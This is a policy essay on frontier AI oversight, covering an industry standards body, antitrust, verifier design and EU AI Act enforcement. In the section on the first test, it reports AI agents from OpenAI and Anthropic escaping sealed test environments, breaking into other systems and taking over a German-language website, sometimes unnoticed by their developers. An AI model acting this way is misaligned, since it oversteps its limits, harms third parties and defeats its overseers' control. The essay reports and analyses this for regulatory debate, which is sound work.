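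Supervision would also slow the body down. The SEC usually has 45 days to act on a proposed FINRA rule and can take up to 240. An AI body that updated its tests every three months could spend half of each quarter waiting for approval, and it couldn't publish secret tests for comment without revealing them. The agency could instead approve the risk limits and the general procedure, and let the body choose the test questions within them.

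These requirements weaken two attractions of the plan. An agency that can overrule the body needs some of the expertise the body was meant to supply, and the president's appointees could use the agency to pressure developers. The law could limit this pressure by allowing the agency to overrule the body only in public, on grounds listed in the statute, and with written reasons.

A private body could also leave a developer with less protection for its speech. Courts have usually held that the Constitution's limits on government don't bind FINRA when it disciplines a member. Anthropic won before Judge Lin because government officials had punished it for its speech. If a standards body did the same without government prompting, the developer might have no First Amendment claim, so Congress would need to write a ban on retaliation into the law.

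### The version without a government

The Trump administration was interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

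The three companies now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for outside testing before release and incident reports, and certify auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. The working group has discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Her appointment would bring expertise, but it would also tie the head of a leading outside reviewer to a body created by companies that METR reviews.

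Certified auditors may not be available in time for the first audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and to settle standards for their internal controls in January.

Other industries have tried self-regulation. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were cutting pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and apparently more slowly. The code had no serious penalties at the time, so poor performers could join just for the reputation. Nuclear operators did better with the inspectorate they founded after the Three Mile Island accident, but it had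 the backing of a government regulator that could close their plants.

An unsupervised body avoids the constitutional problem because it has no public power, but it faces a greater antitrust risk. In the 1970s, an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft both a question to the committee about a rival's design and the committee's reply, which implied that the design was unsafe. His company's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society had not profited from the scheme.

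A joint slowdown would be riskier still, since competitors who agree to delay products may be breaking the law even if they do it for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei therefore asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Bessent told Congress that the labs wanted a liability exemption and should not get one (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). An antitrust waiver is different from a liability exemption, because a company could be allowed to discuss safety with its rivals and still have to pay for any harm it caused.

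### Who would control the gate

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The proposal exempts models below the frontier, so most small companies would face no tests. The danger of a cartel is greatest for a newcomer that reaches the frontier, because it would then have to pass the tests of a body that its established competitors fund.

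FINRA has the same conflict in a milder form. It has thousands of members, so it can lose one firm's fees without much trouble, and its public governors must outnumber its industry governors. If five AI developers equally split a budget a tenth the size of FINRA's, each would pay about $28 million a year. That is very little for them, but the body would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis goes further and recommends that no industry money go to the people who define "safe", though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This seems right, because deciding how much danger to tolerate is a public choice and costs little.

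Open-weight developers have a different complaint. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, one of the Chinese labs nearing the frontier, argues that security comes from broad access instead of technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Defenders can inspect and adapt a model they can download, but the developer can't recall it, so a test before release is more valuable. TechCentral also notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Congress could bar American companies from hosting a model that hadn't passed, but people could still download it from abroad.

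Free-market critics doubt that the body is needed. Zuckerberg argues that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Safety advocates object that an industry body would be too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules, and Amodei has called for a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set minimum standards that could rise but never fall. That would stop an industry-friendly board from relaxing them, but it could lock in a mistaken standard.

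### One checker or several

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could choose among competing verifiers. A single standards body would remove that choice, so it would not need to please developers to keep its business. But no competitor could embarrass it by finding what it had missed, and once it had approved a model, it would have a reason to defend that decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any verifier has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain dangerous flaw, and that verifiers' mistakes are independent. With one body as the only verifier, the flaw gets through 10 percent of the time. If a developer can try five verifiers until one approves, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If two verifiers both have to approve, it falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But requiring two approvals also blocks more safe models. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10 percent of them,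 the share blocked rises to 19 percent.

A single body's mistakes also affect every developer at once. If its hacking test misses a weakness, all five leading developers could release models with that weakness. Separate verifiers would be less likely to overlook the same thing, but only if they used different methods. If they all learned their methods from METR, or all followed one certified procedure, they would offer less protection than the same number of verifiers using different methods.

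The shortage of experts is an argument for having fewer organisations test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster than building a private market from nothing. The same reasoning favours a single standards body at first. It could do the routine tests itself. For the models closest to the limit, it could also assign a second team at random, so that neither the developer nor the first team chose its members.

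## The European Union's AI Act: a public regulator bound by law

Hassabis didn't name the public agency that would supervise the standards body. In the European Union, the AI Office already supervises developers directly. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer and press the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Neither the developer nor the model needs a licence, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

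### Duties that grow with the model

The Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they trained and tested the model. They must tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. A developer that releases a model openly under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

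Systemic risk is the EU's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission is reviewing that figure, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the extra duties for these models. Developers must test them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from hackers.

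The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Unlike the American definitions of catastrophic risk, the European one sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, which leaves officials more room to decide what counts.

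The duty to reduce risk goes beyond California's requirement that a developer follow its own framework. In Europe, the Commission could decide that the imaginary developer's 99 percent rule on hospital break-ins leaves too much risk, even if the developer follows it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify in detail how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts supplied much of the detail in a Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. A developer that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code, while one that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission some other way.

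*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any part of the code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own safety framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, and gives it to the AI Office. It must also have qualified independent outsiders test any model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and publicly but found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty. That exception could matter a lot while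 experts are scarce. The developer also chooses the testers, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act only requires tests, and its preamble presents independent outside testing as one option alongside internal testing. Meta could therefore argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough.

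### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its legal powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its first legal step is usually a request for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

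The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets evaluators get the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, along with any access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass the same tests. Anthropic withheld the design of its models from METR, but it could not lawfully withhold it from the Commission if an evaluation required it.

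Before August, the Commission also depended on companies' goodwill. It spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. OpenAI had been quicker to offer access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the experts for its own evaluations. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have contracted with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This removes the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But many of the best evaluators work with developers, so a strict reading of the independence test would exclude people the Commission needs.

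After an evaluation, the Commission can ask for changes under Article 93 if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. In the hospital example, it could ask the developer to block accounts that keep requesting help with break-ins, if the danger extended well beyond one hospital. The FRONTIER Act has no clear equivalent of this power, which falls between a verifier's advice and an emergency order. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make it binding.

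Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a company withdraw a model from the European market, but the penalty for refusing is a fine, so a rich company might pay and keep selling. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, therefore has a point in telling MLex (2026) that fines are the AI Office's strongest weapon, though his claim that the office can't keep a model off the market overlooks Article 93.

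The July regulation also lets the Commission order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial (prima facie) evidence that the developer broke the Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse within 45 days. A developer might persuade a court that the Commission has claimed too much power, since Article 93 mentions only requests.

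### A fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover

Article 101 caps a fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the calculation is

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The maximum fine is $600 million, because that is far above €15 million (roughly $17 million). The FRONTIER Act's top daily fine for a procedural violation would take 600 days to add up to the same amount.

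The €15 million cap applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because above that level 3 percent of turnover is more than €15 million. A start-up with €100 million in turnover can be fined up to 15 percent of it, so the cap is proportionally harsher on small developers. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the developer had promised under the Code.

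### The first test: agents that broke into other systems

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' first break-ins in July 2026, days before the Commission's new powers took effect. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", referring to the OpenAI case (The Next Web). Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

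In late August the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. About a week later, researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language website. The Standard (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report about the takeover. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission had not named any recipients until then.

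The AI Office sent both companies more questions on November 6, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had reports of single incidents but no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason was that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report can't fix that unless developers also monitor their agents well enough to notice an escape.

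OpenAI responded to criticism over the German website by saying that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. That is a reasonable response for minor oddities in testing, but it is less convincing when agents take over a stranger's website.

The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by December 5. If it opens them, it will still have to prove that the companies broke the law.

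### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, contains two exemptions for research. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to apply to a commercial product. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

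OpenAI could argue that the second exemption applies because it meant to test its models in a sealed environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves such an environment. On this view, the test became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face, whatever OpenAI intended.

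The Commission has suggested two ways around the exemption. One is that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, as the Commission told MLex. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It exempts certain models used purely internally, but not models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. But a safety test is not obviously the kind of internal use the preamble refers to.

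A Commission official made the other argument in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The precautions that might have prevented the escape all belong to the testing phase, so if the Act starts to apply only after the escape, it is hard to say which duty the developer had broken by then.

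People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg of a better theory, that the incidents could show the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk, supports this theory because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption should also be weaker for any model in the tests that was already on sale in Europe. The companies could still object that the July disclosures concern conduct from before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. But the duties took effect a year earlier, and a failure that continued into August would be easier to punish.

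Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, wants the Commission to settle how the Act should be interpreted. The Commission plans to decide case by case, which Lagodinsky thinks is "not enough for legal certainty". His objection is a good one even for people who want the companies punished, because a regulator that interprets an exemption only after choosing whom to investigate can fit the interpretation to the company. Parliament and the member states could remove the doubt by amending the Act to require safe containment during tests.

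### What restrains the Commission

Each request for information or access must state its legal basis and purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before officials take a measure against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, officials can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Similar exceptions in American law helped the Pentagon and could help a future Secretary of Commerce.

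Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions if they promise confidentiality, but the Commission's internal documents and correspondence are generally excluded. Anthropic proved retaliation in California largely with a Pentagon official's memo and emails, and a developer in Europe might have trouble getting similar evidence.

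A developer can then go to the EU courts. If the case is about a fine, judges can substitute their own view and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An American judge reviewing an order under the FRONTIER Act would mostly ask whether the official had been reasonable. EU courts can also annul a decision for "misuse of powers", meaning that officials used a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Retaliation fits this definition well, but judges demand strong evidence of the hidden purpose and rarely find it.

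The courts do overrule the Commission in big cases. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was flawed, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The dispute lasted fifteen years, which is a very long time in AI. A developer can ask a judge to suspend a decision while the case is pending, which matters more for a ban on a model than for a fine, which the company can get back if it wins.

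The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. This makes it harder for officials to ignore a danger quietly. But the panel only advises, so it can't stop an investigation it thinks is unjustified.

Member states have more influence over the rules than over individual cases. A committee of their representatives backed the July regulation. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, but neither the board nor the committee can veto a fine.

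### Where politics can still get in

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. National governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them. The Commission investigates each case, makes the final decision and sets the fine. It also has other goals, such as building up Europe's own AI industry, and the French company Mistral competes with the American companies that the Commission may soon investigate. The Commission has shown no sign of favouring Mistral, but the procedure doesn't rule that out.

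American pressure may push the Commission the other way. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different technology law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Next Web reports that he also threatened "substantial" tariffs. A commissioner worried about car exports might let an AI case drop. The Commission would then have no decision to defend in court, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the case was dropped because the evidence was weak or because the Commission feared tariffs.

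A regulator with legally protected independence, like Europe's data protection authorities, would be less exposed to both kinds of pressure, but also less accountable to voters. Parliament can remove the Commission, which matters because taking a popular model off the market in 27 countries is partly a political decision. A reasonable compromise would be for independent officials to investigate and publish their findings, and for the Commission to have to explain publicly any decision not to act on them.

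### Too costly, too slow or too weak

Companies have complained that the Act could hold back innovation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Testing and paperwork cost a small developer proportionally more than they cost Google, and the 10^25 threshold covers models that American laws do not. Supporters can answer that the heavier duties never apply to most firms. A business that adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers that follow the Code also have less to prove.

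Other critics think enforcement is too slow. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had sent questions but opened no case over the incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants early use of the powers, argued in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But the Commission has to understand what happened before it accuses anyone. The Pentagon went from ultimatum to blacklisting in days, and the blacklisting did not survive Judge Lin's review. The delay would be harder to excuse if a model were causing serious harm, but the Commission could then use an interim order.

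Staffing is a more serious weakness. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit was about as small. Touzet would concentrate the staff on the few developers with the most capable models. Outside experts and the scientific panel can add knowledge, and the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but its staff still have to judge what they report.

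The EU also weakened the Act's timetable in July 2026, when amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the same amendments banned, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

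Critics can fairly see the delay as a reward for lobbying, though the European Commission says that consultations in 2025 revealed practical problems with carrying out the Act. The delay left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and it needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states. Changing which models face the heaviest duties would be easier, because the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object.
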